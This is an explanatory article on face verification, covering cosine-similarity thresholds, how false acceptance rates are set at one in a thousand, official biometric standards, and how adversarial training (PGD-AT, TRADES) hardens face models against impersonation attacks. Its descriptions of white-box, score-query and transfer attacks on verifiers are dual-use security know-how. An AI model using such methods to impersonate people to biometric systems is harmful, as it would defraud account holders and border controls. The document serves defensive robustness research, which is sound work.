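# Adversarial Training and Certified Robustness in Face Recognition, Tested Against Transfer-Based Impersonation at a False Acceptance Rate of One in a Thousand

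## How face verification works and how impersonation attacks it

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to approve payments, and border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph. Face verifiers rely on neural networks, and a person who alters a photograph slightly, in a carefully chosen way, can make the network mistake one face for another. Researchers have responded with models designed to resist small image changes. Do these models also stop an impostor who used a different model to create the altered image?

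Hardening a face model against small changes to a photograph may not protect it from impersonation, because an impostor does not have to keep the changes small. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, attacked face models with newly generated faces rather than altered photographs. Whether an impostor's image is accepted also depends on how strict a threshold was chosen for the verifier.

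### From photograph to decision

Logging in to an account with a selfie is an example of face verification. The system compares the selfie with a template of the account holder's face stored at enrolment. In current systems, a neural network produces the template. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) describe this arrangement in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* and distinguish verification, a one-to-one comparison with a claimed identity, from identification, a search through a gallery of many people.

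Before the selfie is compared with anything, a detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, report that alignment raised one Google model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%. The network then receives a small square crop. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and a network that turns each crop into 512 numbers.

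Those 512 numbers are the embedding. They define a direction in a space of 512 dimensions, and the verifier compares two embeddings, a and b, by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The verifier accepts the selfie if the similarity is at least the threshold τ and rejects it otherwise. Some studies instead use the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, which gives the same decisions because that distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

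Kim, Paik and colleagues put typical thresholds at an angle of at most 70°, a cosine similarity of about 0.34. In *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark for face models, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) chose the threshold that classified the most test pairs correctly. For a public ArcFace model, that threshold converts to a cosine of 0.284, or about 73.5°, which is slightly looser. Such low thresholds make sense because two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. Faces are not spread out so evenly, however, so evaluators have to estimate the threshold from large numbers of real face pairs.

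### People the model has never seen

A bank cannot retrain its network each time a customer opens an account, so a verifier has to work on people it was not trained on, and researchers test it on such people. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap between the people in their training and test sets. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) held back about a million images of people absent from training.

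Developers still usually train the network on a naming task. A final layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, and the network learns to place each photograph nearest to the right person's direction. Developers then discard that layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. Schroff and colleagues objected that one then has to hope the embeddings will work for new faces. Their objection is reasonable, because the network can name a person correctly by placing a photograph only slightly closer to that person's direction than to anyone else's, whereas verification requires all images of one person to lie close together.

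Margin losses close much of that gap by making the naming task harder. Let θ now be the angle between an embedding and its own person's direction, and θⱼ the angle to the direction of some other person j. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, required cos θ to exceed cos θⱼ by a fixed margin m. ArcFace adds the margin to the angle itself, and its loss for one photograph is

−log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

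where the sum runs over all the other people in the training set and s is a constant, 64 in the ArcFace experiments. Deng and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, about 29°. An embedding 40° from its own person's direction therefore receives the score of one that is nearly 69° away, and training goes on pulling it inwards long after the name is right. Both methods also fix the length of every embedding. Wang and colleagues give the reason: the final comparison uses only angles, and a network free to vary the lengths could lower its loss by lengthening the embeddings of easy faces.

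Deng and colleagues measured the effect on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. Embeddings lay on average 34° from the centre of their own person's cluster under the same loss without a margin, and 28° with the ArcFace margin. The average angle from one person's centre to the nearest other centre rose only from 65.6° to 66.6°, so for strangers the margin worked mainly by tightening each cluster. Kim, Jain and Liu found that margin losses still produced most of the best results in 2025.

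The margin separates different people's embeddings, but the loss does not limit how far an embedding moves when somebody changes the pixels, so a margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Wang and colleagues argued that the margin makes a small disturbance near a decision boundary less likely to cause an error. However, Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinarily trained models and concluded that accurate methods such as ArcFace and CosFace do not substantially improve robustness.

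### Counting errors and counting attacks

Three rates describe how a verifier behaves at a given threshold. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator collects 1,000 genuine pairs, each showing one person twice, and 20,000 impostor pairs, each showing two different people. The verifier accepts 960 of the genuine pairs, so its true acceptance rate (TAR) is 96%. It accepts 20 of the impostor pairs, so its false acceptance rate (FAR) is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The evaluator then presents 200 attack images, each meant to pass as a particular other person, and the verifier accepts 60 of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. If those 200 images had been ordinary photographs of strangers, the verifier would have accepted 0.2 of them on average.

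For a fixed set of images, raising τ cannot increase any of the three rates, because every pair accepted at the higher threshold is also accepted at the lower one. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the FAR at the same threshold. Studies also define success differently. Yang and colleagues count every attacked pair that the verifier gets wrong, which for impersonation includes pairs it would have accepted without an attack. Including those pairs makes a negligible difference at a FAR of 0.1%, but it may matter at a looser threshold.

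Official documents define the error rates slightly differently. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry body's rules for certifying biometric products, define FAR over whole transactions, which may each include several attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online login, use "false match rate" for the chance that a single impostor comparison passes, which is closer to the FAR in the example. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, ten times stricter than one in a thousand.

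FAR describes the zero-effort impostor, who presents an unaltered face. With Q different images to try, that person's chance of being accepted is at most Q times the FAR, so ten tries at one in a thousand give at most a 1% chance. Neither NIST nor the FIDO Alliance treats the rate as a measure of security against a determined impostor. NIST restricts the use of biometrics partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". According to a note in the international standard, which the FIDO Alliance reproduces, comparisons between different people, once known as impostor trials, do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors are present.

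The zero-effort impostor is a useful baseline, and some published attacks do not beat it. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses it for comparison because, under the conditions the paper studies, no earlier attack based on "master faces" (images meant to match many people at once) had done better.

### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker may try to make the verifier accept an image as a chosen other person (impersonation), or may only try to avoid being recognised (dodging or obfuscation). In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) designed eyeglasses that could produce either result for the wearer.

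Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than evasion. To evade recognition, an attacker only has to move an image's embedding out of the region around their own template, and almost any direction will do, whereas an impersonator has to move it into the region around one particular stranger's template. Raising the threshold τ makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. A defence's record against evasion is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists impersonation, even on the same model.

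### What the attacker knows

The most powerful attacker has the target model's weights, and can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the similarity score and change the image accordingly. Researchers call this a white-box attack. It is a severe test, though Kilany and Mahfouz note that it may not arise in practice because designers seldom release their models' parameters.

Other attackers can only send images to the target and see its output. If the target returns similarity scores, they can mount a score-query attack. Most such attacks choose each new image based on the previous score and need a great many queries. Kim and colleagues point out that defenders can detect this pattern, and their own method instead requests scores for 100 faces, fixed in advance, in a single batch. A target that returns only "accept" or "reject" reveals less information to the attacker.

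In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, so they create the image using a surrogate model they own, then submit it to the target without any earlier queries. *Adv-TGD* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker has full use of three other face models and no access to the target. Transfer attacks work when separately trained models respond to the same features of an image, but their success is uneven. Kim and colleagues observed that some faces consistently fail to transfer under both their own method and an older one, and that attacks relying on transfer tend to have lower success rates.

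A model that withstands a white-box attacker, who has its weights, will also withstand a transfer attacker, who does not, if both are limited to the same set of image changes and the white-box test found the most damaging change in that set. This is because the white-box attacker could have submitted any image the transfer attacker made. It no longer follows if the transfer attacker uses images from outside that set.

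### How much an image may change

Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest pixel change they allow. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels consists of 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The budget limits the difference between the original and altered numbers, which is commonly measured in two ways.

Under the maximum-change norm (ℓ∞), an attacker may change every colour value in the image at once, each by no more than the budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so its budget limits all the changes combined. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, an attacker could change every value by about 0.0026, which is less than one step, or change a single value by half its range.

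The two kinds of budget are easy to confuse but differ greatly in size. Changing every number in an image by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of 8/255 × √37,632, or about 6.1, which is about twelve times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. A defence that works against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 may therefore give no protection against an attack that another study would also describe as small.

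A synthesised face has no budget in this sense, because there is no original photograph to stay close to. The faces Kim and colleagues generated are meant to look unlike the person they impersonate, and can differ from that person in obvious attributes such as gender.

### The two defences

At each step, adversarial training alters the training images within a chosen budget to make the current model fail, then trains the model on the altered images. The evidence that it works comes from testing, so a stronger attack within the same budget may still succeed.

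A robustness certificate proves that a given decision will stay the same if the pixels change by less than a certain amount, called the certified radius. One way to get such a proof is to use a 1-Lipschitz model, in which a change to the image never moves the embedding by more than the size of that change.

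## Setting the threshold at one false acceptance in a thousand

Adversarial training and 1-Lipschitz design both produce a model with its own similarity scores, so an evaluator has to set a new threshold for each defended model before attacking it. At the strict threshold, a model accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostor pairs. The evaluator needs little more than a sorted list of these pairs' scores to find the threshold, but its reliability depends on the number of pairs and who is in them.

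### From impostor scores to a threshold

The evaluator collects impostor pairs of people absent from the model's training set, computes the cosine similarity of each pair, and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. A FAR of 0.1% allows one acceptance per thousand pairs, or 20 in 20,000, so for 20,000 pairs the evaluator sets the threshold τ between the 20th and 21st scores. If the 20th score is 0.312 and the 21st is 0.308, a τ of 0.31 accepts exactly 20 pairs.

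τ stays fixed from then on. An evaluator who chose it after seeing the attack scores could set it, perhaps unintentionally, just above the scores of the attacks tested. The FIDO Alliance also requires the threshold to stay fixed during testing and to be the same for false acceptances and false rejections. Otherwise, a vendor could report a low FAR at one threshold and few false rejections at another. The evaluator therefore measures TAR at τ, on genuine pairs, before presenting any attack image. A model with a TAR of 50% rejects half of its real users, even if it stops every attack.

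Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, followed much the same order. For each model, they found the distance between embeddings that gave a FAR of 0.1% on a public test set, and counted an impersonation as successful only if the attack image's embedding was closer than that to the target's. They chose the low rate to bring the test nearer to real applications. They paired 100 source faces with 100 targets, and all 10,000 pairs were classified as different people before the attack, so no success came from a pair that already matched.

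The pairs used to set the threshold can come from a different dataset than the one used for the attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using random pairs from one large face collection and ran their attacks on another. This keeps the threshold independent of the attack data, but the FAR on the second collection may differ from 0.1%, so evaluators should measure it there too.

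### Why each model needs its own threshold

The same cosine similarity can mean different likelihoods that two faces belong to one person, depending on the model. Suppose that one model's impostor scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and another's follow one centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top 0.1% of a bell curve begins 3.09 standard deviations above its centre, so the thresholds for one false acceptance in a thousand are about 0.25 and 0.61. The first model accepts a pair that scores 0.4 and the second rejects it. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the centre, which is a good reason to find the threshold by sorting the measured impostor scores and counting down to the top 0.1%.

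Comparing published thresholds often means converting them first. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2 cos θ

and so cos θ equals 1 minus half the squared distance. Yang and colleagues list a threshold of 1.432 for the public ArcFace model, which gives 1 − 0.716, the cosine of 0.284 mentioned earlier. The direction of the test also reverses, because a verifier accepts small distances and large cosines. It is easy to go wrong here, since some studies, including Zhong and Deng's, use the plain distance without squaring it. Anyone who mistook 1.432 for a plain distance would get a cosine of −0.025, a threshold that more than half of all pairs of random directions would pass.

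After this conversion, the thresholds that Yang and colleagues used for their 15 ordinarily trained models range from 0.16 to 0.46. Five of those models share a network design but were trained with different losses. Their accuracies are all between 99.2% and 99.7%, but their thresholds range from 0.22 for the CosFace loss to 0.46 for a related margin loss. These thresholds were chosen for best accuracy, but strict thresholds also vary. At a FAR of 0.1%, Rosberg and colleagues accepted pairs closer than 0.76 for ArcFace and 0.31 for MagFace, another margin-trained model, so a pair at a distance of 0.5 would match under ArcFace but not under MagFace.

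Using an undefended model's threshold for its defended version can overstate or understate the defended model's robustness. If the defence lowers all similarity scores, the old threshold is too strict, and the model will seem to resist attacks while also rejecting many genuine users. If the defence raises them, the old threshold is too lenient, and the model will seem weaker than it is.

### Three pairs out of three thousand

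Many face recognition studies set their thresholds on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Its standard test has 6,000 fixed pairs in ten groups of 600, with 300 impostor pairs in each group. A threshold set at a FAR of 0.1% therefore accepts three of the 3,000 impostor pairs.

Three acceptances are too few to estimate the FAR precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.29%, and true rates outside it would make the observed count implausible. At a true FAR of 0.02%, a test of this size would produce 0.6 acceptances on average, and three or more about 2.5% of the time. At 0.29%, it would produce 8.7 on average, and three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The interval is valid even though the evaluator chose τ to produce exactly three acceptances, but it assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same people appear in several pairs, the real uncertainty is larger.

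If two models have strict thresholds set on LFW, one model's true FAR could thus be several times the other's, and the model with the higher FAR would look easier to impersonate for that reason alone. Running more attacks does not correct this. Zhong and Deng's 10,000 attack pairs give a precise success rate at the threshold used, but they set each model's threshold on LFW, and any error in it affects all 10,000 results in the same direction.

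Results from Rosberg and colleagues show how much can depend on a few pairs. On LFW, a FaceNet model rejected 7.8% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1% and 38.4% at a FAR of 0.01%. The reported accuracies imply that it accepted three impostor pairs at the first setting and none at the second. Excluding those three pairs meant rejecting another 30.6% of the genuine pairs, and a single mislabelled pair could have such an effect. The rejection rate was also 38.4% at a FAR of 0.001%, because with 3,000 impostor pairs, both 0.01% and 0.001% allow no false acceptances. On a different dataset, FaceNet rejected 3.0% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1% and 12.9% at 0.01%.

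Larger impostor sets narrow the interval. *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, from the EU border agency Frontex, recommend at least 30,000 impostor comparisons for measuring a FAR of 0.1%. At that size, a FAR of 0.1% corresponds to 30 false acceptances, and the 95% interval narrows to about 0.07% to 0.14%. With 300,000 comparisons, it is about 0.09% to 0.11%.

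Comparing everyone with everyone else produces many pairs from few people, since 245 people form 29,890 different pairs. However, each person then appears in 244 pairs, so one person whose face resembles many others can add many false acceptances. An evaluator can account for this by repeatedly resampling people rather than pairs and recomputing the FAR each time.

A larger set does not correct for unsuitable photographs. Press pictures of celebrities may give a precise FAR, but one that is wrong for a gate that compares passport photographs with camera images. Frontex advises border agencies not to rely solely on the supplier's settings and to choose the threshold using data from the gates. It suggests comparing each traveller's live image with the passport photographs of the previous ten travellers as well as with the traveller's own. Each crossing then adds ten impostor comparisons, so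 3,000 travellers are enough for the recommended 30,000. Frontex also recommends checking the FAR at least periodically, for example once a year, and adjusting the threshold if necessary.

### One threshold for different groups

An overall FAR of 0.1% can hide large differences between groups of people. If half of the impostor pairs in a test came from each of two groups, FARs of 0.02% and 0.18% would average 0.1%, but an ordinary impostor in the second group would be nine times as likely to pass. The overall FAR also depends on which pairs are tested. Randomly drawn pairs often combine a man with a woman or a young person with an old one, and a verifier usually rejects these easily. At the same τ, the FAR among people of the same sex and similar age is likely to be higher than the overall FAR.

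NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gave accuracy separately for black women, black men, white women and white men, and Identity Week's *FIDO Alliance launches global certification program for biometric identity verification* reports that recent NIST evaluations found that performance differed across demographic groups. In its rules for online login, NIST requires every group to meet the limit on false matches under one fixed threshold, because it considers a separate threshold for each group unfeasible. In practice, the group with the highest impostor scores then determines τ, and every other group faces a stricter threshold than it needs to meet the limit.

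To apply the same rule at 0.1%, an evaluator needs a large set of impostor pairs for each group. LFW is far too small, because a group with 300 of its impostor pairs would be allowed only 0.3 false acceptances.

### Strict and best-accuracy thresholds

The best-accuracy threshold minimises total errors on a test set, so accepting a stranger counts the same as rejecting a genuine user. This is a reasonable way to rank models on LFW, where genuine and impostor pairs are equally common, but it is less suitable for a login system. NIST notes that operators usually choose a threshold that keeps false matches low, since a rejected user can try again or log in another way.

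Accuracy is also a poor guide to the FAR. The public ArcFace model in Yang and colleagues' benchmark classified 99.5% of the 6,000 LFW pairs correctly, so it made about 30 errors. If all 30 were accepted impostors, the FAR would be 1%, ten times the strict rate. If half were, it would be 0.5%, and if all 30 were rejected genuine pairs, it would be zero. The SphereFace model's accuracy was 98.2%, so its FAR could be as high as 3.6%.

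A best-accuracy threshold is therefore often looser than a strict one, and the gap differs from model to model, which complicates comparisons of defences. If adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy, its best-accuracy threshold may move to a different FAR, and it and the undefended model would then face the same attack at different FARs. Strict thresholds keep the FAR equal, within sampling error, so the loss from adversarial training appears as a lower TAR.

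### Which official rules use one in a thousand

Frontex's guidelines for automated border gates require a FAR of one in a thousand (0.1%) or less for face verification and advise that false rejections should not exceed 5%. Several other rules are stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets a false match rate of 0.05% for faces in the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU, and requires that fewer than 1% of genuine attempts fail. NIST used to require one in a thousand for online login, but Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST moved to one in 10,000 because the technology had improved and to align better with standards such as the FIDO Alliance's.

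| Source | Use | False acceptance limit | False rejection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontex | Automated border gates | 0.1% | 5% (advised) |
| European Commission | Entry/Exit System, faces | 0.05% | 1% |
| FIDO Alliance | Remote identity checks, level 2 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% |
| NIST | Online login | 0.01% | 5% (advised) |

The FIDO Alliance also sets looser laboratory limits. At level 1 of its remote identity checks, a laboratory test with as few as 25 people only has to show a FAR below 1%, but the vendor must document a rate of one in 10,000 or better from its own testing. For biometric components built into login devices, the laboratory limit is 1% or 0.01% depending on the level, though the document's table and text are inconsistent about which levels require the stricter limit.

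The FIDO Alliance also allows for sampling error by applying each limit to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so the measured rate has to be lower than the limit. A verifier with a research threshold that gave exactly 0.1% on the test pairs would fail a 0.1% limit applied in this way. A result at the strict threshold thus describes a verifier set up roughly as Frontex requires but in a way that NIST's current rules would not allow.

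The Commission's decision also contains a figure of 0.1% with a different meaning: the limit on false matches per search in identification, where the system searches a whole gallery. In a gallery of a million people, one false match per thousand searches corresponds to about one per billion comparisons.

### Ordinary impostors and chosen ones

FAR is the probability that cos θ reaches τ when the two images show different people drawn at random from the test population. An impersonator does not choose images at random, so the relevant quantity is the highest similarity to the target's template that any image available to the attacker can reach. Because FAR is an average, a low FAR does not limit that maximum. Even on LFW, a verifier that accepts three of 3,000 impostor pairs will accept those same three every time somebody submits them.

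At a FAR of 0.1%, in a collection of unaltered photographs of 5,000 strangers, one each, the verifier would accept five as a given person, on average across target identities. The attacker has to find out which five without querying the verifier. A surrogate model helps to the extent that its scores agree with the verifier's, and altered or synthesised images give the attacker more candidates than the photographs already at hand. FAR does not measure how easily an attacker can find or make an image that the verifier accepts.

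Official tests therefore measure attacks separately, and their limits for attacks can be far higher than those for ordinary impostors. One of the FIDO Alliance's levels for login devices allows a FAR of 0.01% but lets the device accept up to 15% of spoofing attempts. For face verifiers, NIST sets a limit of 0.01% for ordinary impostors and recommends less than 7% for spoofs. These spoofs are objects or recordings presented to a camera, so the limits do not cover transfer attacks in general. *Personal identification* (2026), a draft specification from the European standards body CEN, separates the cases further, with one test for telling lookalikes apart and a vulnerability assessment that includes masks, make-up and images injected directly into the system.

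## How adversarial training hardens a face model, and what it costs

An impersonator needs an image whose embedding lies close to the target's template, so one way to harden a verifier is to make its embeddings difficult to move. Adversarial training attempts this by altering photographs to fool the model throughout training and teaching it to identify the people in them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. This form is called PGD-AT because it uses projected gradient descent to search for the alterations.

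### One training step

Yang and colleagues adapted PGD-AT to face models for RobFR. Their objective is

min over ω, W of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ, W ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

xᵢ is one of n training photographs, yᵢ is the name of the person in it, and δᵢ is a change to its pixels no larger than the budget ε. The network f, with weights ω, produces the embedding. W holds one direction for each person in the training set, and L is the naming loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to the photograph can cause, and training searches for weights that keep it low.

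Each training step begins with the weights fixed and a search for the worst change. For every colour value in the photograph, the program calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it by a fixed amount α in that direction:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

Clipping reduces any change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and nine moves of 1/255, so a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Reaching either limit takes eight moves in the same direction, one fewer than the nine used.

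The program then keeps the altered photographs fixed and updates the weights as in ordinary training, shifting ω and W slightly to lower the loss on those photographs. Because this changes the model, the program searches again at the next step.

A low final loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the model on its training photographs if the search always found the worst case. A short search can miss it because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their experiments used small image classifiers, and random restarts can still miss a rare, higher peak.

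The search also slows training. The nine moves and the weight update each require a forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

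### How TRADES differs from PGD-AT

PGD-AT computes its loss only on altered photographs. Zhang and colleagues instead divided a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds: images it gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

L( p(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

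In a model trained to name people, p(x) is the list of probabilities it assigns to the names. The first term is the ordinary naming loss on the unaltered photograph. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered photograph differ from those for the original, and is zero when the two are identical. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives this KL version of the second term, which Zhang and colleagues state more generally, and sets 1/λ to 6, the value they recommend for small photographs.

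PGD-AT compares the model's output for the altered photograph with the correct name, whereas TRADES compares it with the model's output for the original. The TRADES search therefore does not need the name. It has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the photograph, because the divergence is zero at the original and its gradient gives no direction to follow.

Developers use 1/λ to choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same increase lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a percentage point. They suggest this is probably because the task is easier.

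The choice of surrogate made a large difference in the transfer attacks. One TRADES classifier was right on 88.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 87.6% on adversarial images made with an ordinary surrogate, but to 70.1% on those made with a PGD-AT surrogate. The white-box attack reduced it to 49.1%. Testing with only the ordinary surrogate would have made the classifier look almost immune to transfer attacks.

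### Why the protection of strangers is indirect

PGD-AT and TRADES both protect the naming task, but developers discard the naming layer before deploying the verifier. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* describes defence as harder for face recognition because it is an open-set task, in which the model must handle people who were not in its training set.

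Neither loss contains a pair of photographs or a threshold. PGD-AT searches for changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct identity, which pushes an embedding away from its own person's direction relative to the directions of other people in the training set. An impersonator only has to cross the threshold τ, and the target was probably not in the training set.

Suppose two strangers' embeddings are 75° apart and the verifier accepts pairs within 73.5°, the limit for the public ArcFace model in RobFR. Turning one embedding 1.5° towards the other is enough for a false acceptance. The same turn would rarely change the identity the model assigns to a training photograph, because the centres of neighbouring clusters are typically more than 60° apart. It would raise the classification loss slightly, so training discourages it, but far less than it discourages a change of identity.

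Adversarial training also helps protect people outside the training set because the network processes every face with the same weights. If training makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes in photographs of the people it was trained on, the embeddings of new faces will probably move less too, but evaluators have to measure how much less.

Developers can also train on comparisons instead of names. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, used a triplet loss, which involves an altered photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else:

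max( 0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ )

The loss is zero only if a is more similar to p than to n by at least the margin μ, where n was the stranger in the batch most similar to the altered photograph. This loss uses the same similarities as a verifier and penalises closeness to a stranger. But it contains no threshold, and the attacks used in training push a face away from its own person rather than towards a chosen target.

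### What RobFR measured

For their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues still took their adversarially trained models from RobFR, which dates from 2020. Yang and colleagues had trained these models on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs, and tested them on LFW. For impersonation, they searched for the smallest change that made the verifier accept each impostor pair, and reported the median size.

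The table gives results for two white-box attacks. The first, an iterative maximum-norm attack, works much like the search used in training but takes 20 steps. The second, the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for the successful change with the smallest Euclidean norm.

| Model | LFW accuracy | Median smallest change, maximum norm | Median smallest change, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR, undefended | 99.7% | 1.25 | 0.62 |
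| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 10.23 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.30 | 2.51 |
| PGD-AT with SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 12.69 | 1.93 |
| PGD-AT with ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 11.42 | 2.35 |
| PGD-AT with CosFace loss | 86.2% | 10.02 | 2.16 |
| PGD-AT with AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 10.64 | 2.41 |

Both columns are in steps on the 255-step colour scale. The maximum-norm column gives the largest change to any one colour value. The Euclidean column gives the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of values, which is a kind of average change per value. For a crop of 112 by 112 pixels with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, 0.62 corresponds to an ordinary Euclidean norm of about 0.47, and 2.14 to about 1.6.

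Impersonation under PGD-AT therefore required a change about eight times as large as under the undefended model in the maximum norm, but only about three and a half times as large in the Euclidean norm. The use of different attacks does not explain this gap, because when Yang and colleagues ran the iterative attack under the Euclidean norm, the median still rose less than fourfold, from 0.64 to 2.37. The models were trained against maximum-norm changes and were less well protected against small Euclidean-norm changes to the same photographs.

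The maximum-norm medians for PGD-AT and TRADES are a little above the training budget of 8, so at that budget the attack failed on more than half of the pairs. A median does not show how small a change the easiest pairs needed, which matters if an impostor can choose whom to impersonate. A stronger attack might also find smaller changes; against PGD-AT, the median was 12.38 for a single-step attack and 10.23 for the iterative one.

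The table is a poor basis for ranking the defences. The CosFace and AM-Softmax losses have the same formula, yet their models differ by 1.2 points in accuracy and by 0.62 in the maximum-norm median, presumably because of training settings or chance. The PGD-AT and TRADES defences differ by less on both measures.

### The loss of accuracy

On the 6,000 LFW pairs, an accuracy of 99.7% means about 18 errors, and 91.3% means about 522. The margin losses work well in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they scored even lower, at 85.0% to 88.9%. One possible reason is that the margin and the attack both make the naming task harder, and the network could not learn it under both.

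These accuracies were measured at best-accuracy thresholds, so the models probably had very different FARs. The undefended model's FAR would be at most 0.6% even if all its errors were accepted impostors. If half of PGD-AT's errors were accepted impostors, its FAR would be 8.7%, or 87 times the strict rate of 0.1%. Moving PGD-AT to its strict threshold would then make impersonation harder than RobFR found, but the model would also reject more genuine users.

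However, differences in threshold cannot explain all of the protection. Shifting the threshold cannot make both impersonation and evasion harder, but PGD-AT did, so the embeddings themselves had become more difficult to move. The median change needed for evasion, measured in the maximum norm, rose from 1.72 for the undefended model to 10.34 for PGD-AT.

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a classifier must lose some accuracy to become robust. They divided a line into stretches as long as the attacker's budget and gave alternate stretches opposite labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly fails everywhere under attack, because a point with the other label is always within reach. Giving every point the same label reduces the error under attack to one half, but the classifier is then wrong half the time even without an attack. The example does not prove that a robust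 face verifier has to be inaccurate, because photographs of two people usually differ by far more than 8/255 in many of their pixels.

Network size may be part of the explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs much larger networks than ordinary training, because they have to learn a more complicated boundary, one that keeps every permitted version of each image on the right side. Another likely reason is that some of the detail that distinguishes similar faces is only a few colour steps strong, and a network trained to ignore changes of that size will be less able to use it.

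### Adversarially trained models from 2025 and 2026

Two recent face studies differ widely on the accuracy cost. Neither reports TAR at the strict threshold for a model hardened against impersonation by small pixel changes, so they do not show that this cost has fallen.

Shapira and colleagues obtained the more encouraging result by fine-tuning two accurate pretrained models with the triplet loss. They trained on unaltered photographs, faces that a generative model had altered in features such as apparent age, pose or lighting, and the same altered faces with pixel changes of up to 24/255 added. At a threshold set for a FAR of 1%, both defended models accepted 99.5% of unaltered genuine LFW pairs, compared with 99.1% for the undefended versions.

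That test used only 216 LFW pairs, so the improvement amounts to one pair. On 156 pairs from a second dataset, one defended model matched its undefended version and the other rejected one more pair. Any drop in TAR was too small to detect in samples of this size, but 215 acceptances out of 216 are compatible with a true TAR as low as about 97.4%. The FAR was also ten times the strict rate, and TAR may drop only at the strict rate.

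The gain in robustness was modest too. Under the strongest version of the researchers' own attack, one defended model recognised 50.7% of genuine LFW pairs, compared with 39.5% for its undefended version. These attacks were all evasion attempts, so the study does not show that a model can now achieve RobFR's eightfold gain against impersonation without losing accuracy. Training each model took about four days on eight graphics processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparation.

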